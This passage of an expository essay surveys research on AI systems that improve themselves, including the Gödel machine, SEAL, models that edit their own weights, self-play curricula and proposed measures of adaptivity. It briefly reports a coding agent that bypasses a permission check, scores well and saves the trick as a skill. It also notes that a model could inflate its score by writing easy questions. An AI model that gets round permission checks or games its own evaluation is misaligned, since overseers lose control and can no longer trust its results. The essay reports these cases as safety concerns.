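Neither camp expects the change to happen all at once. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a gradual rise in automation, and the AI Futures Project replies that its own model has no jumps either. It compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to measure the steepness, which Cunningham includes in his collection. By this measure, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

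Two technologies can differ in kind even if the change from one to the other is gradual. Ocean shipping moved from sail to steam over much of the nineteenth century, and for decades many ships had both sails and engines. Those ships were borderline cases, but sail and steam were still different kinds of propulsion. Steamships depended on coal instead of wind, so navies that used them had to set up coaling stations around the world, which sailing fleets had never needed.

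AI research could change in a similar way, with people and AI systems sharing the decisions for years. Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster whom Cunningham quotes, suggests two milestones for such a period. The first is "adequacy", when AI systems can just barely keep a field going without people. The second is "parity", when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people. On a ship with both sails and an engine, parity would come when losing the engine delayed the voyage more than losing the sails. Observers might be able to date parity only to within a few years, but they could still tell the beginning of the transition from the end.

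Laws and forecasts often need a single numerical threshold. The economist William Nordhaus, for example, defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. An economy growing at 21% hardly differs from one growing at 19%, but statisticians can check whether growth has passed 20%.

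## Systems that change how they are trained

Adaptivity can't be measured as a percentage, as economic growth can, but systems can be compared by how much of their own learning they can change. The table lists what a system might change, from shallowest to deepest.

| What the system changes | What persists afterwards | What people still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer within one task | Nothing | The weights, the memory and all of training |
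| Its memory, or another part of its scaffold | Notes, skills or tools that later sessions load | The weights and all of training |
| Its weights, under a fixed rule | New weights | The source of data, the objective, the update rule and its settings |
| Its training data and settings | New weights, and sometimes more skill at choosing data | The update rule, the architecture and the test of success |
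| Its learning rule or architecture | A different way of learning, which affects every later update | The test of success and the goal |
| Its evaluator or goals | A different standard for judging every later change | Perhaps only the starting point and the budget |

The shallowest kind of self-improvement changes only one answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this test-time scaling. A model reasons for longer, or produces many answers and returns the most common one, and usually keeps nothing once the task ends. Changes to memory last longer. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, scores well on the task, and saves the trick as a skill for later tasks.

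A system can also change its weights without deciding anything. Some of the models Niu and colleagues cover adjust a few of their weights while in use, to make their predictions more confident. An engineer chose that objective and the update rule, and the model applies them to whatever data arrives. Writing a note in a memory file may take more judgement than this kind of update, even though it is listed as shallower in the table.

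Gong and colleagues treat the depth of a change separately from how long it lasts and how much of the loop runs without people. One agent might redesign its learning rule and lose the new rule the same day, while another might only add to its notes but do so unsupervised for a year.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that could change anything in the table, as long as it first proved that the change was worth making. Its software starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning method, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms, which are formal statements about its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. The usual goal is to maximise the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

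$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the present, and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. The proof searcher works through possible rewrites of the software, together with possible proofs about them, until it proves a statement of this form:

$$u(\text{switch to the new code now}) > u(\text{keep the old code and go on searching})$$

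The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the axioms or even the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so the machine doesn't make a small improvement if waiting for a larger one is worth more. The proof must also cover the rewrite's effects on all later rewrites, so the machine needs no separate procedure for improving the way it improves. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given the axioms and the goal.

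The machine can change its goal, but only if it first proves that the new goal is better by the standard of the old one. Improvement in this sense doesn't have to make the machine more capable. If the highest reward comes from pressing a lever forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

The proof requirement makes the design impractical, mainly because nobody has the axioms that the proofs would need. To prove that halving the step size in training would make a model better at fixing software bugs, for example, a system would need axioms about which bugs people will report next year and how billions of weights will respond to the change. A better theorem prover wouldn't supply those axioms. Even with them, the usefulness of some rewrites might be unprovable, because Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains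 true statements it cannot prove.

Some rewrites are easy to prove worthwhile. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines, which would almost certainly save more time than the change takes. Such gains soon run out, as they do when a compiler compiles itself.

### What testing gives up

Practical systems test whether a change helps rather than proving that it does. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), the paper on the agent that edits its own scaffold, calls the proof requirement impractical and uses experimental evidence instead.

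Testing a change can't establish with certainty that it helps. Suppose a useless change has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If a system tries 50 useless changes, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit this risk with an error budget that covers all the tests a system ever runs. For example, the first test might allow a 2.5% chance of error, the second 1.25%, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. But later tests need much stronger evidence, which takes longer to collect. The guarantee also covers only the objective that somebody chose to test.

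Testing also compares only how the new and old versions perform today, so it rejects a change that does slight harm now but would make a much better one possible later. The Darwin Gödel Machine can get stuck for this reason, so it keeps an archive of earlier versions to branch from. Schmidhuber had tried another approach in the 1990s, the "success-story algorithm", which undid any self-modification that had not led to faster reward over the longer run. This method takes long-term effects into account, but only after they have happened.

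### Learned optimisers

Long before language models, researchers tried to make the learning rule itself something a machine could learn. In the equation for pretraining, people choose the update $-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k)$. A learned optimiser replaces it with the output of a second network, $g$, which has weights $\phi$ of its own:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + g_\phi\big(\nabla L(\theta_k)\big)$$

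An outer round of training adjusts $\phi$ until the first network learns quickly on many practice tasks. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and two colleagues used ordinary gradient descent, the method in the original equation, for this outer training. In 1992 Schmidhuber had sketched a network that changes its own weights, including the weights that produce the changes. He and others published a modern version in 2022.

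A learned optimiser changes the learning rule, which is one of the deeper levels in the table. But people choose the practice tasks and run the outer training, and afterwards the rule's parameters $\phi$ normally stay fixed. The network that uses the rule does not control any of this.

### One cycle of SEAL

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) place SEAL, the system they describe in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, in this tradition of learning to learn. SEAL keeps the learning rule fixed and has a language model write the training material. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had to learn short passages of text well enough to answer questions about them later without seeing the passages.

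The cycle starts when the model reads a passage and writes five different lists of things that follow from it. Zweiger and colleagues call each list a self-edit. A training program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each list. Each copy then answers questions about the passage from memory, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades the answers against a key. The program keeps the best of the five lists and trains the original model to write lists like it. It discards the fine-tuned copies, along with the facts they learned from the practice passages, so the original model learns only to write better training material.

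One round used 50 passages and, with three repeats of each test, took 750 fine-tuning runs and about six hours on two high-end chips. After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues compared SEAL with simpler methods on new passages. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly, first after training on one passage at a time and then after training on 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
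|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own lists, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

So the small model learned to write material that suited it slightly better than material from a much larger model. But the researchers' wording of the instruction mattered at least as much. When they asked the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, instead of listing implications, it reached 49.4% without any reinforcement learning. Two rounds of SEAL with that instruction raised the score to 55.6%. Across the five instructions they tried, two rounds added between 2.5 and 11.4 points.

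In a second experiment, a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, chose its own training settings for solving puzzles from ARC, a benchmark where the solver works out a rule for changing a grid from a few examples. For each puzzle, the model chose how to create more examples from the ones given, such as by rotating the grids, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. SEAL's choices led to a correct solution in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning and none when the model only saw the examples in its prompt. With settings designed by people, the model solved every puzzle. The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts each, and the researchers had selected puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

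In principle, a self-edit could be any code that changes the system. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that it and SEAL limit self-edits to data and settings, which a fixed procedure then uses to update the system. The space of all possible edits is too large to build and test.

### Forgetting

SEAL's scores come from copies of the model that learned their material all at once. A system that improves itself over a long period has to learn one thing after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Neural networks are bad at this, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights store many different things, so an update that teaches a new passage changes weights that an old passage depended on, and nothing in the update protects the old passage.

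Zweiger and colleagues tested for forgetting by giving a model eight passages in a row. They updated the model using a new self-edit for each passage, then retested it on all the earlier ones. Performance on the earlier passages gradually declined as the updates accumulated, though the model never collapsed completely. SEAL had no protection against forgetting, so the result is a baseline and not a limit on what is possible. The researchers suggest penalising edits that harm earlier tasks, or restricting updates to directions in the weights that earlier tasks don't use.

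Even slow forgetting would be a serious problem for recursive self-improvement. If a model lost 2% of its remaining knowledge with each update, only about 36% of the original would be left after 50 updates. The model could also lose skill at writing good self-edits, which would make it worse at improving itself. A laboratory can avoid this by starting every round from the original weights, but then no round builds on the last.

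### Models that edit their own weights

In SEAL, the model chooses the training material and gradient descent calculates the new weights. In November 2026, two groups removed gradient descent and had a model write the changes to the weights itself.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested a method they call self-rewriting on four sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. In each session, the model received a report on its mistakes in practice mathematics problems. It could write code to read and change its weights, and run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited version with the original or to examine its internal activity. The software blocked the model from calculating gradients.

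In one session, the 27-billion model saw that 80.5% of its answers ran out of space before they ended, although 96% of the finished ones were right. It compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers and tried to weaken the difference in its later layers, which made things worse. It then tried an early layer, where it took the direction $u$ that separated the two kinds of answer and weakened it by 5% in two weight matrices:

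$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

This edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Larger gains came after the researchers added a check on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit an edit. In eight sessions with this check, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits, which scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The best edit simply raised one setting by the same amount in all 48 layers of one type. The original model had often run out of space before finishing an answer, and in one case had repeated a single sentence 549 times. The edit cut the share of answers that ran out of space from 33.6% to 26.1%, a fall about as large as the gain in accuracy. It therefore probably mainly helped the model to stop, and taught it no new mathematics.

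Fan and colleagues also stress that the model in use only got better over the eight sessions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every session started from the original weights and differed only in its random seed, so later sessions couldn't build on earlier ones. Three scores in random order will rise one time in six.

The smaller models failed. Most of the 2-billion-parameter model's code didn't run, and it made no edit. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights, solved nothing in its own tests, and withdrew its edits at the end. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that lowered its score from 47.5% to zero. The researchers conclude that the ability emerges with scale. This is plausible, but each smaller model had only one full session on its own weights, while the largest had twelve.

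Each model also had to repair a damaged copy of itself, in which noise had replaced eight rows of one weight matrix. The 27-billion-parameter model found the damaged matrix, where the largest weight was 1,397 times the typical one, and capped the extreme values. The copy went from solving no problems to solving 33% of new ones, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The model had also changed 19 other matrices, and without those changes the copy would have solved 55%. An undamaged model did the reasoning throughout, so the experiment did not test whether a damaged model can repair itself.

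In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) removed the step that returns the model to its original weights. In their system, SelfWrite, each accepted edit becomes part of the model, and the edited model writes the next edit. They ran five generations with Qwen3.8-27B. In each generation, eight separate sessions each produced a candidate edit, and the software kept the best edit if it beat the current model on 500 hidden problems.

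Accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. The gains over the five generations were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and zero points, which show no sign of acceleration. On 500 other problems, which played no part in choosing the edits, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.75%. A smaller gain is expected there because picking the best of eight noisy scores favours lucky candidates. Even this gain could be luck, since Fan and colleagues gave each of their problems twice as many attempts and still had margins of error of about 1.5 points in either direction.

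Zhang and Li write that the edited model remains an effective editor. But they didn't run a comparison in which the original model wrote all five edits, so we can't tell whether the edits made the model better or worse at editing, or had no effect. All the problems were also in mathematics, so they wouldn't have revealed whether the model had forgotten some of what it knew about other subjects, such as history or French.

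### How deep these systems go, and who runs the outer loop

In SEAL, the model can change only its training data, plus a few settings in the puzzle experiment. The models that edit themselves are harder to classify. They changed only their weights, but they had no fixed rule for calculating the change, so in each session the model in effect invented a small learning rule for a single use. In self-rewriting, that rule was lost when the session ended. SelfWrite passed the best editing programs from earlier generations on to later ones, and it comes closest of these systems to a lasting change in how a model learns. However, people had supplied part of the method, since the prompt suggested comparing the model's activity on right and wrong answers. The best edit in self-rewriting relied less on people, because it didn't use the tool they had provided for weakening a direction.

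People ran the outer loop in all of these experiments. They chose the subject, decided how many rounds to run, set limits on the edits and wrote the test of success. Neither self-rewriting nor SelfWrite let the model decide which edits to pass on. In self-rewriting, the model saw the result of the check and decided whether to submit, but no later session inherited its choice. In SelfWrite, later generations inherited edits, but a fixed rule determined which ones.

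Self-improvement goes from bounded to open-ended at the table's last row, the evaluator or goals. Fixed outside criteria determine which changes are kept in bounded self-improvement, while an open-ended system can also change those criteria or the process of improvement. SEAL, self-rewriting and SelfWrite are all bounded, and there are good reasons to build them that way. Gong and colleagues warn that if a system revises its evaluator using outputs the evaluator has already approved, the evaluator's blind spots can get worse with each round. For example, if the evaluator learns from tasks that the coding agent completed by getting past the permission check, it may come to rate that trick as good work.

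These experiments also don't show adaptivity in the full sense, because the models changed their data or weights on researchers' instructions. Adaptivity probably requires the ability to make such changes on request, but a model could have that ability and never use it unprompted.

SEAL also depends on people to supply questions and an answer key for every practice passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. That would let SEAL learn from almost any text, but it would also give the model control over part of its own evaluation. The model could then raise its score by writing easy questions, without learning more.

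## Systems that choose what to learn

A system chooses what to learn when it decides which tasks or skills to practise next, and the practice then changes the system. SEAL wrote its own study material but did not choose what to learn, because people chose every passage it studied.

Active learning, an older technique, lets a system choose its examples but not its task. A program that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous might select only the photographs it classifies with the least confidence for doctors to label. When people set the curriculum, such as easy problems before hard ones, the system makes no choice. An agent that picks a research problem does make a choice, but it can run the experiment and report the result without getting better at anything.

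A system that seems to plan its own learning may be following a rule that people wrote. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) distinguishes planning by the agent itself from planning by a mechanism people programmed. Most systems built so far mix the two.

### Learning progress

A learner needs some way to tell which tasks are worth its time. One candidate is learning progress, meaning how fast its error on a task is falling:

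$$P_i = e_i^{\text{before}} - e_i^{\text{now}}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on task $i$, measured before and after a fixed amount of practice. The learner practises whichever task has the largest $P_i$. Suppose it has three to choose from:

| Task | Error before | Error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding single digits (already mastered) | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Predicting the tosses of a fair coin (noise) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
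| Forming French plurals (learnable) | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

A learner that chose the task with its largest error would choose the coin. So would a learner that wanted novelty, because every long run of tosses is a sequence it hasn't seen before. Both would stay with the coin forever, since practice doesn't reduce the error and new tosses never run out. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that can't stop watching static on a screen. A learner that follows learning progress would choose the French plurals and move on once it had mastered them.

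Progress is harder to measure than it looks in the table. With 100 tosses per test, luck alone typically moves the error on the coin by about seven points between tests, nearly as much as the real gain on plurals. The learner also has to try a task before it can measure any progress, which takes many trials when there are thousands of tasks. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), agents built on language models predict their own learning progress and use the predictions to choose among many goals.

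### Absolute Zero

In 2025 two groups had language models write their own practice problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model both propose and solve problems. To make a problem, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out one of these three parts from the others. It may have to find the output, an input that would produce the output, or a program that fits several examples, and Python checks its answer.

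Python also screens the proposals. A program has to run without errors, avoid a list of risky packages and give the same output twice. The model earns a reward for each problem it proposes, based on the share $s$ of its own attempts that solve it:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula gives the highest reward to problems that the model nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a problem solved once and 0.5 for a problem solved four times.

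The reward measures how hard a problem is now, which isn't the same as learning progress. For example, a proposed program might scramble a long number and print whether the result is odd. It passes all of Python's checks, but if the scrambling is too complicated to follow, the model can only guess. As with the coin, it will be right about half the time, and it will earn about 0.5 for proposing such problems however long it practises. *Tool-R0* (2026), which uses a similar method to teach models to use software tools, acknowledges that its own difficulty reward may be an imperfect guide to what a model can learn.

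The method still worked well. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small open model, and its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. The overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points for 3 billion weights, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. On tests that resembled the practice problems, the smallest model levelled off while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

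The "zero" in the name refers only to the practice problems. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, and people chose the three kinds of problem.

### R-Zero and its decline

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without an outside checker. They started with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is:

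$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A question earns the full reward of 1 if five of ten answers agree, 0.2 if nine agree, and nothing if all ten agree. The system also penalizes questions that resemble others in the same batch. After some training, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven answers agreed. The Solver then trains to give the most common answer, and the next round begins.

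This loop has no step that distinguishes a hard question from a badly worded one. If a question has two equally plausible readings, the Solver's answers may split evenly between them. The question then earns the full reward and passes the filter, but it teaches the Solver only to prefer one reading.

Huang and colleagues followed a model with 4 billion weights for four rounds. They used Google's Gemini to estimate how many of the Solver's training answers were right.

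| Round | Average mathematics score | Training answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the score fell in the fourth. As the questions got harder, the most common answer was wrong more often. But wrong answers can't fully explain the drop. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round, when about 71% of its training answers were right, while the larger model kept improving until fewer than half were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on its own output also makes a model less varied and strengthens its biases. When they had one model do both jobs, its score peaked after the first round and then fell steadily. Still, none of the three model sizes they followed fell back to its starting score within four rounds.

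Learning to ask good questions accounted for more than half of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain, since the model reached only 45.0 with an untrained Challenger. It contributed less for a model twice the size, which went from 48.6 to 52.1 with an untrained Challenger and to 53.7 with a trained one. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a system that turns written stories into optimisation problems. The system's average accuracy fell from 81.6% to 75.1% when its proposer was not trained.

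### Why the supply of good problems runs out

Several groups studied these declines in 2026. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that stability depends mainly on which problems enter training, and that most researchers had been wrong to focus on fixing the reward. As in Absolute Zero, they had a small model write Python programs and predict their output. They varied both the rewards and the entry check, which admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice.

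The model started at 14% accuracy. With the check it reached 67% to 71%, even when its reward for solving was only agreement among its own answers. Without the check it fell below 1% under every reward tested. When the reward was agreement, the model learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. When Python graded the answers, the model's training pool filled with programs whose output was ambiguous, so it learned nothing from the grades. The check also had to be fairly strict. In runs that rewarded agreement, accuracy stayed at 65% if a fifth of the bad programs got through and dropped to 0.4% if two-fifths did.

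Even in the stable runs, learning stopped at about step 440. It was fast for about the first 160 steps, then slower while the model practised on stored problems. By the end, fewer than 1% of the programs the model proposed were usable for training. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found a different reason for stalling in much longer runs. Their proposer learned to make problems hard by making them needlessly complicated. By the end, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions that joined several statements with "or", and proving them didn't help the solver with anything else. To correct this, the researchers started from a fixed set of 3,323 theorems and asked the proposer for easier theorems related to the ones still unproved. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scored each new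 theorem for relevance and clarity.

With the Guide, a model with 7 billion weights was still improving after 200 rounds. By then it had proved more of the theorems than a model with 671 billion weights could prove in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model, which had made millions of attempts at those theorems and related ones. Still, the result shows that a self-made curriculum can keep improving a model for much longer than R-Zero's three rounds. People helped the system choose what to learn by supplying the theorems, the proof checker and the Guide's instructions.

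Subjects outside mathematics and code usually have no such checker. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that without a way to measure success, the proposer has no measure of how hard a task is, so its tasks may swing between trivial and impossible. The proposer also tends to favour tidy, familiar tasks over rarer ones, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor. *J-Zero* (2026) tries to cover subjects without a checker by training a judge alongside the challenger and the solver, although the judge relies on predefined pairs of better and worse answers.

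### Open-endedness

If every self-made curriculum eventually runs dry, it would help to know what it would mean for one not to. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition. A system is open-ended, from the point of view of some observer, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the system's $T$-th product after seeing the first $t$. The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ that is harder to predict:

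$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of its past always makes a given product easier to predict, so that for any $t < t' < T$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

A television showing static fails this test because it stops being novel. Once an observer learns that every shade of grey is equally likely, later screens are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to a new random pattern, each switch is surprising, but the system isn't learnable because the earlier patterns don't help the observer predict the next one.

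AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind that improved by playing against itself, meets the definition of open-endedness. Its products are the successive versions of the player. Professionals found its moves surprising, and people who studied those moves got better at playing against it, but later versions could still beat them. Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended but narrow, because it could only discover how to play Go. Go is also a finite game, so the surprises would eventually end, and the definition therefore allows for a time limit. AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, was open-ended for about a month of training before its new abilities levelled off.

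Open-endedness in this sense concerns what a system produces, and it's compatible with bounded self-improvement. The rules of Go decided the winner of every AlphaGo game, and AlphaGo could not change them. Those rules also partly explain why self-play lasted so much longer in Go than in R-Zero. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's proposer stagnates early, and suggests that this happens because questions in ordinary language have no check comparable to the rules of a game.

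Under this definition, a series of new aircraft designs isn't open-ended for a mouse, because the mouse can't learn anything from it. By the same reasoning, an AI system whose discoveries went beyond human understanding would stop being open-ended for people at the point where many would say it had become a different kind of technology. Hughes and colleagues treat this as a reason to build systems that people can continue to understand.

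### The case that current models don't learn

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, think all this is still far from how children learn. A toddler with a new toy may bang it on the floor, watch another child use it or listen to a parent's instructions, and switch between these as she likes. Infants also look longer at patterns of intermediate complexity, and so make a curriculum for themselves. An AI model, by contrast, learns "essentially *nothing*" after its release. Before release, engineers choose its data, the order of its training stages and its rewards. Dupoux and colleagues call this outsourced learning.

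Their proposed architecture has three parts. System A learns by observation, predicting what it will see or hear next. System B learns by action, through trial and error towards a goal. System M monitors signals such as prediction error, uncertainty and learning progress, and uses them to control which data the other two systems get and whether they learn or just act. In the toddler's case, System M might turn her attention to the other child, have System A learn from what she sees, let System B try to copy it, and later replay the afternoon from memory.

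The three parts depend on one another, so it is hard to know where to start. Dupoux and colleagues propose to copy evolution. An outer loop would choose the starting state of all three, let each agent live a simulated life, score that life with a fitness function and adjust the starting state for the next generation. Each life provides one data point, so the search might need millions of lives. They present the design as a blueprint, without experiments, and expect fully autonomous learning across many subjects to be decades away.

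The critique is right about who decides what a model learns, but it understates how much happens after release. An agent that saves notes for later sessions retains some information, and models have now edited their own weights. Even before release, people no longer make all the choices. In the post-training contest described earlier, AI agents spent six days deciding how to train another model. The model being trained had no part in those decisions, so its learning was still outsourced, but to other AI systems rather than to people.

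Freedom to choose what to learn may not be enough either. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. A surprise test at the end covered all six. The people got no extra reward for learning recipes, yet they gradually explored and learned. Most of the models either kept brewing one potion they had worked out or did surprisingly badly. Prompting some of them to reason step by step helped only a little.

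The five models date from 2025, but Molinaro and colleagues reached the same conclusion with the newer GPT-5.4. Repeating a known recipe is reasonable if the aim is to succeed on every turn. The experiment is therefore evidence of what models do by default, and a model trained to seek learning progress might behave differently.

### Who chooses when people fix the reward?

A sceptic could say that none of these systems really chooses what to learn, because people have already made the choice and the systems only fill in the details. People decided that Absolute Zero would practise on Python and wrote the formula that rewards its proposals. People also wrote the instructions for R-Zero's Challenger, which call for competition mathematics problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

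The usual reply is that evolution fixed human drives too. Nobody chose to like sugar or to be curious, but we still say that someone who takes up chess has chosen to learn it. The design by Dupoux and colleagues relies on the same idea, since people would write only the fitness function and the environments. Dupoux and colleagues also point out that evolution selected for reproduction but gave animals drives that stand in for it, such as play and exploration, which sometimes lead to behavior that doesn't serve reproduction, as in addiction. A fixed reward therefore doesn't determine what a learner learns.

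The reply does show that a system with a fixed reward can still choose, but how much it can choose depends on what the reward leaves open. A curious person might take up chess, sailing or Sanskrit, whereas Absolute Zero's reward only lets it choose among Python puzzles. Huang and colleagues widened the range of their own system a little by removing the instruction to write only mathematics. The Challenger then also wrote questions about logic and common sense, and their 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher overall.

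The comparison with evolution also fails in two ways. First, researchers can intervene partway through an agent's life, which evolution can't do. Bailey and colleagues, for example, read the theorems from a long trial run, noted their flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to address them. Second, people can act against the purpose that shaped their drives, for example by using contraception. Even System M, which would choose what an agent learns, would follow rules fixed for the agent's whole life, so the agent could change what it learns but never how it chooses what to learn.

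## Proposed tests of whether a system is adaptive

In 2026 researchers published several tests that could distinguish adaptive systems from ordinary ones. The tests give different results even for a thermostat, partly because some count the decisions people still make and others check for a particular structure inside the system.

### Counting the decisions people make

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, defines adaptivity by how little people have to decide. He uses "hyperparameter" broadly, for anything fixed before the system meets a task, including its architecture, its prompt template and any defaults inherited from a software library. An adaptive system should need no such choices from people for each new task, perform about as well as a system that experts tuned by hand, and reconfigure itself using what it works out about the task. His Adaptivity Index turns the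 first two requirements into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha = \left(1 - \frac{h}{h_{\max}}\right)\rho$$

Here $h$ is the average number of settings people must choose to use the system on a new task, $h_{\max}$ is the number for a hand-tuned specialist, and $\rho$ is the system's performance as a share of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, a system that needs five and performs 95% as well scores about 0.86.

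The formula leaves out the third requirement, that the system reconfigures itself. A large model that never changes after training could score 0.95 if it needed no settings, although Kriuk says such a system isn't adaptive. An ordinary thermostat would score 0.9 if it held the temperature 90% as well as an industrial controller. An engineer installing the controller may have to tune three constants, whereas the thermostat needs no tuning for a new house beyond the temperature people want.

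The index would also rise if an AI agent, instead of an engineer, chose another model's settings. Kriuk's second version avoids this by asking how far the system sets each of its own hyperparameters:

$$\mathcal{A}(S) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} w(h)\,\alpha(h)$$

In this version, $\mathcal{H}$ is the full list of settings, and $h$ now stands for one of them. The value $\alpha(h)$ is 0 if a person or a default fixed that setting and 1 if the system infers it from the task. The weights $w(h)$ reflect importance and average 1. Someone has to choose the list and the weights, and both affect the score. A system that infers one setting out of ten scores 0.1 if all have equal weight, but 0.5 if that setting has half the total weight.

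Kriuk calls the index "intentionally crude" and reports no experiments with it. He gives the human nervous system as an example of a very complex system that needs few outside settings. People therefore score well on the index, but partly because evolution fixed their innate settings. A machine with the same settings would score lower if an engineer had chosen them, even if it learned in the same way.

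The July 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* sorts systems along two axes instead of scoring them. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour in use, what it learns in training, its evaluator, or the research process. The second is how closed the loop is. A person may review every change ("human in the loop"), audit the results of automatic checks ("human on the loop"), or play no part in the review ("closed loop"). Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey describe "human on the loop" systems with fixed outside criteria.

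A closed loop can be quite simple. An online shop's recommender has one if it retrains every night and goes live after an automatic check, whereas a schoolchild whose teacher marks every exercise would count as having a human in the loop. This axis therefore measures supervision, which matters for safety, but is a poor measure of the ability to learn. The survey also points out that both axes take the objective as given, so neither measures whether it is still the right one. A system that improved its answers, then its evaluator and then its research methods would appear in three cells of the grid, but the grid would not show that these were stages in one system's development.

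*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) sets a stricter test, which excludes any loop that needs human intervention. The system must also learn from fresh data, keep its changes, repeat the cycle and meet a condition of self-reference. If the rule on intervention were applied to people, it would exclude any child whose parent corrected her.

### Looking for a structure inside the system

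Most training pushes a single number, such as prediction error, as low as it will go. Ran (2026), in *Endogenous Regime Switching Driven by Scalar-Irreducible Learning Dynamics*, argues that this prevents a system from reorganising itself indefinitely. He describes learning as a flow, $\dot{x} = F(x)$, where $x$ is the state of the system and $F$ gives the direction in which it changes. Learning is "scalar-reducible" if some quantity $V$ never rises along the way:

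$$\nabla V(x) \cdot F(x) \le 0$$

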